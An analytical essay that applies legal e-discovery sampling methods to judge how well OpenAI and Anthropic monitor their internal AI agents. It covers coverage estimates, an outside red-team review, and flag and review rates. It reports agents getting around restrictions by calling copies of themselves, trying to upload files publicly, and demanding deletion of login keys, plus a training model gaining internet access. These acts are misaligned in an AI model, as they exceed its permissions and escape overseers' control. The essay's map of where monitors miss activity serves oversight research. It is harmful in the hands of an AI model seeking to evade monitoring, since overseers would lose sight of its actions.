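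### Relevant documents that people read and rejected

The calculation above also assumes that reviewers correctly labelled every document they read. If a reviewer marks a relevant document irrelevant, the company won't hand it over, and an elusion test won't find it because the test samples only unread documents.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for e-discovery specialists by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, shows how much this can matter with an invented collection of 5,000,000 documents:

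| | Read and marked relevant | Read and marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant on a second look | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and assumes the reviewers' count of 250,000 relevant documents is correct, so it estimates recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The example is extreme, since 40% of the sampled documents that reviewers had marked irrelevant were relevant, but real reviews have shown gaps of similar size. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on documents from an Irish lawsuit. ACEDS lists five of its results in which the elusion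 test overstated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points. In the worst, the elusion test gave 91% and the fuller method gave 55%. ACEDS selected these five results, so they do not show how large the error usually is.

The law firm Redgrave LLP found a gap of the same size in a 2026 comparison of a generative AI tool with a conventional TAR review, using about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing. An elusion sample for the conventional review turned up no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how either review had treated them. Measured against his labels, the conventional review's recall was 64%. That figure rests on only 73 relevant documents and has a margin of about 11 points either way, but even the top of that range, 75%, is far below 100%.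 The firm attributes the difference to relevant documents that its contract reviewers had read and rejected. The classifier also learned from those incorrect labels.

AI developers could make the same error. If a monitor flags a transcript and a tired reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag, a sample of unflagged transcripts will not reveal the mistake. If the developer then uses dismissed flags to make the monitor less sensitive, similar transcripts may go unflagged.

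### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known remedy comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case against American chicken producers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered every party to check its review in the same way once it believed it had found substantially all the relevant documents. Maura Grossman, the special master who drafted the protocol, also co-wrote the Irish comparison, so the two are not independent endorsements of the method.

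The order divides the collection into three groups and requires a random sample from each:

- 500 documents that the review marked relevant;
- 500 documents that a human reviewer marked irrelevant;
- 2,000 documents that nobody read because the classifier had excluded them.

If the party did not use a classifier, there is no third group and the second sample grows to 2,500. The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of each one's group and earlier label. A lawyer who knows the case then labels them all again. This lawyer may have worked on the original review but must not see the earlier labels during the check, because someone who knows that every document has already been rejected will tend to reject it again.

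To estimate recall by the method in the table above, the party multiplies the relevant share of each sample by the size of the group it was drawn from, then divides the number of relevant documents found by the sum of the three results. The order does not require a confidence interval, although the interval could be wide. For example, if 5 of 500 sampled documents from a group of 750,000 were relevant, the estimate would be 7,500 missed documents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2,400 to 17,400.

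The opposing side receives a table listing all 3,000 documents, with each document's original group and new label. It also receives copies of the relevant documents that the review had missed, except privileged ones. Both sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they disagree, the special master decides, and she can require more review and another round of sampling. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure may be acceptable and a higher one may not be, depending on what the missed documents contain. One new email about fixing prices could matter far more than ten more copies of a known price list.

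I think this part of the protocol would be the most useful for AI developers to copy, because a recall figure gives the same weight to trivial rule-breaking and stolen credentials. Outsiders could judge a monitor much better if they saw the transcripts it missed, or at least a description of each.

The protocol applies only to the documents that remain after the parties have narrowed the collection with keywords or other filters, and it assumes that this remaining set is complete. ACEDS points out that if keywords catch half the relevant documents and the TAR review finds 70% of those, overall recall is only 35%. A party could follow the sampling rules and still report 70%. To address this, the order requires parties to disclose any filters they used beyond the agreed ones and any files they could not process, such as encrypted documents. The transcripts that reviewers could not reach in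 the earlier example should also be reported.

Later courts have used the protocol when parties proposed something weaker. In a 2025 dispute over insulin prices, Express Scripts, one of the defendants, wanted to validate its review with an elusion sample that left out documents its quality-control team had checked. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the judge feared this would make the results "opaque and potentially unreliable". She ordered validation modeled on the Broiler Chicken protocol, with samples from the full set of documents under review.

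She did not give the plaintiffs everything they wanted. Express Scripts had said it would aim for a recall of at least 70%, but she declined to impose a binding target. She also thought it was too early to make the company disclose which group each sampled document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs could not scale each sample up to its group to check the recall figure themselves.

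### A guaranteed limit on what was missed

Litigants mostly argue about estimates. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead work out what one can guarantee from a sample, and their analysis covers any process in which a filter selects items for later review.

The paper first proves that checking the selected items, however thoroughly, cannot put an upper limit on the number of relevant items that were excluded, much as a sample sets no limit on what lies outside its frame. An auditor who looks only at selected items sees the same thing whether all or none of the excluded items are relevant, so a valid limit must allow for all of them being relevant. The same applies to a developer who reviews only flagged transcripts, however carefully.

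The remedy is to sample at random from the excluded pile. For each possible number of missed items, the auditor calculates the chance of drawing a sample with no more relevant items than the actual sample. The upper limit on missed items is the highest number for which this chance is at least 5%. This method extends the reasoning behind the 3/n bound to samples that contain relevant items and to piles of a known size. The limit holds with at least 95% confidence for any sample size, without approximation.

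With 18 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000, the limit is about 12,000 missed documents in the pile of 900,000. The interval given earlier reached 12,800 because it also allowed for error in the other direction. If the company has read all 100,000 documents it handed over and confirmed that 80,000 are relevant, recall is at least 87%.

When nobody has checked all the selected items, auditors can sample those too. In the paper's example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Auditors label 300 of the 70,000 excluded sentences and find none relevant, which gives an upper limit of 853 missed sentences. They also label 500 selected sentences and find 100 relevant, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 relevant sentences among those selected. If both limits hold, recall is at least 85%, and the auditors can be 95% confident that both do. If one of the 300 excluded sentences had been relevant,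 the upper limit would have been 1,287.

The paper also shows that no other way of choosing items can do much better than this. To guarantee that fewer than m relevant items remain among N excluded ones, an auditor must read on the order of N/m of them, even if none are relevant and the auditor chooses each item in light of the previous results. For example, suppose an auditor wants to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 5 bad transcripts remain among 900,000, using a method that succeeds at least 95% of the time when there are none. Any such method requires reading at least 162,000 transcripts on average, while a simple random sample would require about 406,000.

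These guarantees hold only if the rule that selects items is fixed before anyone looks at the audit labels and the labels are correct. Both conditions are hard to meet in AI monitoring.

### When the monitor changes after the sample

Suppose the pile of 900,000 consists of unflagged transcripts, and reviewers find 18 bad ones in their sample of 2,000. Engineers study the 18 failures, rewrite the monitor's instructions until it flags all of them, and run it again. The same sample now contains no unflagged bad transcripts, so the 3/n bound would give a limit of about 1,350 in the whole pile. But the revised monitor may catch little more than those 18, in which case about 8,000 other bad transcripts remain unflagged.

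The engineers were free to use the sample to improve the monitor, but they can't use the same sample to show that it improved. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow developers to learn from audit labels if they draw fresh ones for the next guarantee or use a statistical method designed in advance for repeated checks. Even with fresh samples, the guarantee does not hold if the developer keeps drawing them until one gives a good result.

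Lawyers also have to decide when to stop reading. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) report that most stopping rules for continuously updated TAR reviews lacked valid statistical guarantees, and propose rules, based on random samples, that do have them. In the insulin case, the plaintiffs wanted reading to pause for validation once successive batches contained 10% or fewer relevant documents. The judge preferred to let Express Scripts decide during the review. Deciding during the review is sensible when nobody can predict how it will go, but it makes a statistical guarantee harder to give.

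AI developers also change their monitors for reasons unrelated to an audit, perhaps because a better model has become available. A guarantee about last week's transcripts still holds after such a change if the developer stored the flags and drew the sample from the unflagged transcripts. The guarantee does not cover next week's transcripts, because a new monitor may then be checking a new version of the AI system. A monitoring report should therefore state which monitor version and dates it covers.

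### When the labels are wrong

Even careful experts mislabel documents. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* points out that in the Redgrave study, the expert whose labels served as the standard later reviewed documents he had marked irrelevant, this time with the AI tool's reasoning in front of him. He changed his mind about ten and moved six more to "borderline". If the ten corrections were right, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents in his own sample. But the AI's explanation may simply have persuaded him, and the study had no second expert to check his changes. An auditor of AI transcripts should therefore probably label each one before reading the monitor's explanation. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, also reports odd patterns of behaviour among experienced barristers that could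 have affected the results if they had gone unnoticed.

Transcripts are likely to be harder to label than legal documents. If a coding agent deletes a folder, the reader has to work out whether the user had asked for that, perhaps in an instruction given hours earlier or in another session. Some misconduct may be spread across several sessions that each look harmless, so no single transcript has a correct label. Most business emails were also written without a future reviewer in mind, whereas an AI system trying to hide something might leave a transcript that looks innocent.

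Dividing by the detection rate corrects the limit for missed problems, as it did for the 3/n bound. At a detection rate of 60%, the limit rises from 12,000 to 20,000. However, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a minimum rate that holds for each relevant item, so an average of 60% isn't enough if readers always miss one type of sabotage. Wrongly marking good transcripts as bad only makes the limit more cautious, but it can make the monitor's recall look better than it is, because reviewers who wrongly confirm its flags credit it with catching more bad transcripts than it did.

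## OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents: two coverage figures

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. In October, two outside groups that had each sent a researcher into the company for three weeks estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models had been eligible for monitoring as of July. The figures describe different activity, so the gap between them does not show that OpenAI had exaggerated or that its monitoring had deteriorated sharply between March and July.

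### The monitor and its alerts

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and run code inside the company. OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* describes the monitor that reads these agents' sessions. In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Dubois and colleagues describe a cheaper but less thorough arrangement, in which a monitor reads only certain kinds of message or the end of a session.

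The monitor reviews an agent's actions after they happen, so it can flag an action but cannot prevent it. It sorts sessions by severity, and the more serious ones reach human reviewers within 30 minutes. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the top level is for rare and grave misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent steadily pursues a hidden aim. Staff from OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams review the moderate alerts.

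Over five months the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories (roughly, transcripts). No real conversation reached the top alert level. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because OpenAI staff had staged attacks to test the system. That is 10 to 100 alerts per million trajectories. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range as 0.001% to 0.01% of trajectories sent to people for review. The share sent for review because of a real problem must be smaller, since many of the alerts came from staged attacks.

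Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI described came from agents too eager to finish a task. Some called other versions of themselves to get around a restriction, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI detected no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in real use, and saw no sign of motives beyond the task.

One case shows how much judgment it takes to assign a severity level. An automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to answer with demands, including one to delete the folder that holds login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion and did not consider it a serious attempt to manipulate the user, but another reader might think the agent was trying to stop the loop.

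### What a clean result from this monitor is worth

Monitoring nearly every session can support a much stronger claim than reading a small random sample. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million sessions and has a 60% chance of detecting each one that involves scheming, independently of the others. If there were four such sessions, it would miss all of them with probability 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. Finding none would rule out four or more at the 95% confidence level. In the earlier example, readers with the same detection rate who sampled 3,000 of 900,000 transcripts could rule out only about 1,500 or more.

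How much a clean result rules out depends heavily on the monitor's detection rate. At a rate of 5%, a clean result would rule out only totals of 59 or more scheming sessions, and if the monitor cannot recognise scheming at all, it would rule out nothing. Nobody can measure the rate directly on behaviour that has never been observed. A model reviewing the work of a copy of itself may also share the copy's blind spots or cover for it. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors, including older models, over each session.

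OpenAI offered one check on the detection rate. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. How much this proves depends on how many reports employees made. If the monitor catches a share r of such incidents, it catches all k reported ones with probability r^k, so the lower bound on r at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/k). Ten reports would support a detection rate of at least 74%, and fifty at least 94%.

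These figures are reliable only if employees report a representative sample of the bad sessions. They probably report the conspicuous ones, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Employees would not report misconduct that an agent hid from them, so the check provides little evidence about scheming.

The monitor's result also places no limit on scheming in sessions outside its coverage. OpenAI disclosed that less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic was not covered, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups, and that it was working to close the gap. If traffic means sessions, that is fewer than 10,000 out of 10 million. With a 60% detection rate, the clean result would be consistent with at most three scheming sessions among those monitored, but up to 10,000 among the rest. The unmonitored sessions may also differ from ordinary traffic, since someone who builds a bespoke set-up for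 an agent is plausibly doing unusual work.

OpenAI's disclosure is still useful because it gives the size of the gap and the kind of activity in it. But the 99.9% figure was the coverage at the time of the announcement, and the tens of millions of trajectories had accumulated over the previous five months, when coverage could have been lower.

### The outside estimate

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety groups, each sent one employee to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the work focused mainly on estimating "the fraction of agentic inference that is monitored" and on whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. Inference means running a trained model. The findings apply to the system as it stood on and before July 21, and the exercise did not evaluate the changes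 OpenAI was already making.

*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports an estimate of how much traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covers agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model and used the Responses API, an interface through which software sends requests to OpenAI's models. Between about 75% and 94% of this traffic was eligible, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the eligible share was 99.2%.

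Other outlets left out much of this detail when they repeated the estimate. The broadcaster CNA described the population as OpenAI's "internal AI agent traffic" from models of that strength and did not mention the Responses API. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, described it as agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models. Neither article included the warning about uncertainty. Both are reasonable summaries for a news story, but readers would need the omitted details to compare the estimate with OpenAI's 99.9%.

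According to Constantin's article, METR estimated that about 10% of *eligible* Codex traffic went unmonitored from May to July because of a gap that OpenAI's staff had noticed before the review and fixed during it. "Eligible" therefore describes traffic that the monitor was supposed to read, whether or not it did. In sampling terms, eligible traffic is the monitor's sampling frame, so the share of all traffic that the monitor reads can't be higher than the eligible share but can be much lower.

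Beyond coverage, the reviewers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid or undermine the monitoring.

### The two figures line by line

| | OpenAI's figure | METR and Redwood's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 99.9% | 75% to 94% |
| Population | Internal coding traffic | Internal agentic traffic through the Responses API |
| Models | No minimum capability | At least as capable as GPT-5.5 |
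| State of the system | March 2026 | On and before July 21, 2026 |
| Unit counted | "Traffic" | "Traffic" |
| Relation to the monitor | Monitored | Eligible for monitoring |
| Who produced it | The developer | Outside reviewers with inside access |

The two figures differ most in the populations they cover. An agent that sorts data or runs experiments may send requests through the Responses API without doing what OpenAI would count as coding. The estimate also starts at GPT-5.5, while in March OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 as one of its strongest models. The two populations may therefore share few sessions or none.

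Codex's 99.2% is compatible with a much lower figure for the wider population, because there may be large gaps in coverage outside coding agents. For example, if Codex produced 70% of the wider traffic and 99.2% of that part was eligible, a total of 75% would mean that only 19% of the other traffic was eligible. A total of 94% would mean that 82% of it was. Codex's real share may be quite different, and its traffic may not all belong to the population behind the wider estimate.

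The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's 99.9% for coding in March and the reviewers' 99.2% for Codex in July. These figures need not conflict, because they are four months apart and the bespoke set-ups that OpenAI listed as its main exclusion may not count as Codex traffic. The 10% gap does not show that the March figure was wrong, because Constantin's dates for the gap begin in May. If the gap had existed in March, 99.9% would have been right only for eligible traffic.

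The two figures thus measure different things and do not contradict each other. A reader of the March announcement could easily conclude that OpenAI monitored 99.9% of everything its agents did, but neither party claimed this, and it conflicts with both figures. Anyone who believed it would have had false assurance about the agents outside coding.

Constantin reports that when the review began, the monitor did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Such runs can cause problems outside the company. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a model in training got limited access to the internet on September 20 despite the measures meant to isolate it, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A coverage figure for coding agents at work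 does not include training runs, so it would be the same even if none of them were monitored.

### What counts as traffic

Both parties used the word "traffic", which could mean sessions, requests, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or hours of running time. The choice of unit can change the coverage figure a lot. Suppose agents complete a million sessions, the monitor misses 1,000 of them, and each missed session is 200 times as long as an ordinary one because the agent worked overnight. Coverage is 99.9% if measured by number of sessions but 83% if measured by length, because the missed sessions are as long as 200,000 ordinary ones.

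Neither unit is always better. A count of sessions shows how many separate pieces of work went unwatched, while a count of tokens gives more weight to long sessions. Rein and Kaufman's phrase about the fraction of inference suggests, but does not specify, a count of requests or tokens. A developer could easily publish both session and token figures.

The conversion below therefore uses "items", whatever those may be:

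| Activity | Share covered | Items outside, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding, March | 99.9% monitored | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Internal Codex, July | 99.2% eligible | 8,000 |
| Internal Codex, May to July, after the 10% gap | About 89% monitored | About 107,000 |
| Agentic Responses API traffic, GPT-5.5 and stronger, July | 75% to 94% eligible | 60,000 to 250,000 |

The third row assumes that 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible throughout those months. Of its 107,000 items, 8,000 were ineligible and about 99,000 were eligible but unread. Someone who had seen only the eligible share would have underestimated the unmonitored traffic by a factor of 13. The fourth row counts only ineligible items, so the number that went unmonitored could be higher.

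The difference between the first and last rows matters for rare misconduct. Suppose ten bad items are scattered at random through the traffic. The chance that at least one falls outside the monitored traffic is about 1% with 99.9% coverage, 46% with 94% coverage, and 94% with 75% coverage. The true chances are higher if misconduct is more common in unusual set-ups that nobody has connected to the monitor.

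### What readers would need to compare them

OpenAI's figure would be much easier to interpret if OpenAI stated which tools it counted as coding agents, what unit it measured coverage in, and what dates the figure covers. Readers would also need to know whether an item counted as monitored once OpenAI sent it to the monitor, or only after the monitor returned a verdict. A session that fails to load or exceeds the monitor's reading limit could count under the first definition but not the second.

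OpenAI would also have to explain how it counted the items its monitor never received. Like an auditor looking for unrecorded sales, it needs a second record to compare against. The best one is probably the logs of the servers that run the models, since even an agent in a home-made setup has to send its requests to a server running the model. Those logs would not cover models running on hardware that doesn't log requests.

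The most useful addition to the outside estimate would be the share of traffic actually monitored, alongside the share eligible. Readers would also need to know whether the wider population includes Codex and training runs, and how the reviewers decided which requests were agentic. The same interface can carry both single questions and steps of long autonomous tasks. Counting many single questions as agentic could raise or lower the percentage without any change in how well OpenAI monitors its agents.

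A range of 75% to 94% is also hard to use without knowing where it came from. It might be a confidence interval from a sample, or it might run from the reviewers' most pessimistic assumptions to their most optimistic ones. The warning about uncertainty in both directions suggests that the true figure could lie outside the range. Readers should not treat it as a 95% interval from a random sample. Even with access to the code and the engineers, the two reviewers ended up with a range 19 points wide, so it is evidently hard to work out how much of a large company's agent traffic a monitor can see.

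### The terms of the review

The reviewers had far more access than outsiders usually get. Rein and Kaufman report that it included OpenAI's internal code, its internal documentation, and the monitor's prompts and settings. The two reviewers also interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises, and had an escort on site.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future. METR described the exercise as a pilot of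 deep access for outside researchers, not an attempt at full public transparency, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI, the company under review, had a say in what the public learned about the review. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private, but the company they audit may not edit their opinion. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold details that would help someone evade the monitor, and Constantin reports that OpenAI redacted the details of one weakness. But a reader can't tell whether any other redactions affect the coverage estimate.

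OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Bot Mutiny notes that the exercise also did not establish the expanded system's current coverage. The estimate of 75% to 94% was already three months out of date when the public first saw it. It would be a mistake to quote it as OpenAI's coverage today or to assume that the expansion closed the gap.

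### OpenAI's reply and later accounts

OpenAI replied that the "findings helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system" and would help shape future work with outside evaluators. In its statement in The Straits Times, OpenAI neither disputed the estimate nor gave a newer one.

A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with more stages. It starts with activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal computations for warning signs, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. "Monitored" could therefore describe a session that a probe scored and no other model read. A single percentage is even less informative here than it was in March, and a reader would need one for each stage. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates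 the monitors. These audits could supply the missing evidence about unflagged sessions if they sample those sessions at random.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers models from training through internal use to public release. In IT之家's summary, OpenAI acknowledges that risk rises once staff can connect a model to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. At that point, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, safeguards built into its systems and real-time monitoring. OpenAI has built a control room that can halt model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. This is of little use for activity that monitoring doesn't cover, because someone has to notice a problem before giving the order.

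The terms for outside reviewers have also improved. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues, who calculated the share of trajectories that people review, belong to Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

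thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees said in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This is much closer to the auditor's practice of making an exception for missing evidence in the opinion itself.

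The same article argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will return for two further assessments covering alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The monitor did not cover runs of that kind when METR first arrived in July.

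## Anthropic's monitoring: flags, human review and outside checks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published how often its monitors flag a transcript, roughly how many they flag each week, and how many of the flagged transcripts people read. It has not published the total number of transcripts. Apollo Research estimated the total from the other figures, and its estimate implies that people read about one transcript in every one to two million.

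The figures come from two documents. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company released in redacted form in mid-August, has an appendix on how it monitors internal use of its models. The other is *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, a September post by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright. In the weeks between them, Anthropic extended its monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", a change it announced on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A calculation that combines the two documents may therefore mix figures from before and after that change.

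### From the monitor to a human reader

Anthropic calls this monitoring offline, meaning that the monitors read sessions afterwards and cannot stop an action. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security practitioner, sets out how much the monitors read. Two Claude models did the work. Opus 4.6 read only the agent's replies. Opus 4.8 also read the prompt, which holds the instructions and earlier messages that the agent was responding to, but it read only samples of the traffic:

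| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written-out reasoning, from common agent software | Opus 4.6, reply only | All |
| Replies with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, reply only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a large potential impact, from common coding agents | Opus 4.8, prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and reply | 0.2% |
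| Everything else | Opus 4.8, prompt and reply | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Nobody can turn these rates into an overall coverage figure without knowing how much traffic falls in each row.

ai.rud.is adds that about half of the tokens from agent software reached Opus 4.8 at some point, although it sampled only 25% of the important tool calls. The likely explanation is that each request to a model carries the conversation so far, so a monitor that samples a late request also sees the earlier steps. Suppose a session has four such tool calls, evenly spaced, and each has a 25% chance of selection. The monitor would then read about 49% of the text on average, but not evenly. It would have a 68% chance of seeing the first quarter of the session and only a 25% chance of seeing the last. An agent's final actions would get the least attention.

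In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the Apollo Research paper that also calculated OpenAI's human review rate, Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as stating that its offline monitors flag "roughly one to two transcripts in every thousand", or about 100,000 a week. An automated stage then filters out likely false alarms, and AI models summarise what the monitors found. About 50 transcripts a week, or one in every 2,000 flagged, reach human readers, who are researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. These researchers almost always read a transcript within a week of its creation.

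### The missing total

Apollo estimates the share of transcripts that humans read by first inferring the weekly total from the number of flags. If 100,000 flags are 0.2% of all transcripts, the total is 50 million a week, and if they are 0.1%, it is 100 million. The 50 transcripts that humans read are 0.0001% of the lower total and 0.00005% of the higher one.

Pistillo and colleagues take the flag rate from the September post and the 50 readings from the Risk Report, and they cite both documents for the 100,000 flags. If Anthropic has hired more readers since the summer, the true share of transcripts that people read is higher, but even with ten times as many readings, people would see at most one transcript in 100,000.

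The total could be wrong in either direction. "One to two in every thousand" might refer to all transcripts or only to those the monitor read. In the second case, the 50 to 100 million are only the monitored transcripts, and the share of all activity that humans review is even smaller. The flag figures also cover only what Anthropic calls its "most-used internal platform". Pistillo and colleagues count Anthropic among the developers that report nearly complete coverage by AI monitors, but they stress this restriction. The figures don't show how much work happens on other platforms.

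These transcripts may be quite short. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. If those agents produced all 50 to 100 million transcripts, each would finish one every three to six minutes, day and night. Each helper agent that a main agent starts may get its own transcript, or the platform may carry a lot of other work. If one long session is split into hundreds of transcripts, people may look into a larger share of sessions than Apollo's rate suggests.

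In the body of their paper, Pistillo and colleagues state more loosely that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at Anthropic. This figure is safer to quote because it is at least a hundred times their detailed estimate and so allows for most of these uncertainties.

The estimate for OpenAI was 0.001% to 0.01%, 10 to 200 times higher than the detailed estimate for Anthropic. This does not show that OpenAI's staff review more thoroughly, because the OpenAI figure concerns coding sessions and many of its alerts came from attacks that staff had staged. The two companies may also divide their agents' work into transcripts differently.

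Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the total. Anyone can already estimate it to within a factor of two from figures Anthropic has released, though a company might normally treat such a number as commercially sensitive.

### What fifty readings a week can support

It is sensible for human reviewers to read the 50 transcripts that the automated stages rate most suspicious. If they read 50 random transcripts instead and found nothing wrong, the 3/n limit on the share of bad transcripts would be about 6%, or 3 to 6 million a week. A targeted sample sets no such limit, so the value of these readings depends on how well the automated stages select the transcripts.

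The monitors cut the total by a factor of 500 to 1,000, and the later stages cut the flags by another factor of 2,000. The Risk Report has a section on evaluations of the offline monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". At least part of the 2,000-fold cut therefore happens in steps that Anthropic has not tested extensively.

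Suppose the monitors correctly flag ten seriously bad transcripts in a week. The chance that a person sees any of them depends almost entirely on those later steps:

| How the later stages treat a bad transcript | Chance that a given one reaches a person | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| No better than a random choice among flags | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Keep one in ten | 10% | 65% |
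| Keep half | 50% | 99.9% |

Anthropic's published figures are compatible with every row. The top row is surely too pessimistic, since a capable model should do better than chance at telling a false alarm from a theft of credentials. But how much better has to be measured, and a model could consistently dismiss one kind of misconduct because the agent gave a plausible reason for it. The human readers would never learn of the mistake, because they would not see the transcript.

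Anthropic could measure this with little extra work. If its researchers also read 50 randomly chosen discarded flags a week, they would have read 650 after three months. If all 650 were harmless and the readers recognised every problem they saw, the upper limit would be about 460 bad transcripts a week among the discarded flags. If the readers caught only 60% of problems, it would be about 770. Neither number is small, but the public currently has no upper limit for this group.

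Anthropic can fairly claim that models have screened a large amount of activity, but not that people have reviewed its agents' work, because people read very little of it. If agents on the main platform often did something conspicuous, such as attacking other staff members' accounts, the monitors would probably flag it many times and a few cases would reach a person. But these figures do not establish that rare and well-hidden misconduct is absent.

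In addition to monitoring, Anthropic's safety case in the Risk Report relies on the arguments that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic judges that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", even with sandboxes, code review and other barriers alongside the monitors. This modest claim fits the evidence better than a claim that monitoring would catch a determined saboteur.

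### The transcripts that no monitor flagged

Neither Pistillo and colleagues nor ai.rud.is mentions people at Anthropic reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, as lawyers do with documents in an elusion test. All the human reading in their accounts of the pipeline starts from flags. Anthropic may draw such a sample without publicizing it. Until it reports a result, outsiders have no estimate of how many bad transcripts its monitors miss in ordinary use.

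People could not read enough unflagged transcripts to rule out rare misconduct. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million is bad, readers who catch 60% of problems would need to read about 5 million and find no problems. A weekly sample of 3,000 could still uncover a fairly common kind of failure that the monitors do not recognise. If readers found no problems in that sample, the upper limit on bad transcripts would still be 83,000 to 167,000 a week.

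A second AI monitor can read far more, and Anthropic already runs two monitors that it could compare. Opus 4.6 reads all of the reasoning replies from common agent software, and Opus 4.8 reads the full context of a quarter of the important tool calls from coding agents. If that quarter is selected randomly, Anthropic could estimate how much Opus 4.6 misses by counting how often Opus 4.8 flags something that Opus 4.6 passed where their coverage overlaps. This would not reveal failures that both overlook, which is a concern because both are Claude models monitoring other Claude models.

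According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened outside the main platform, in traffic that the monitor sampled at 0.2%. That rate alone does not show how likely the monitor was to detect them, which partly depends on what it sampled. If it sampled whole transcripts, it had a 1 in 500 chance of checking any particular one. If it sampled single requests, it had a 63% chance of checking at least one from an agent that made 500.

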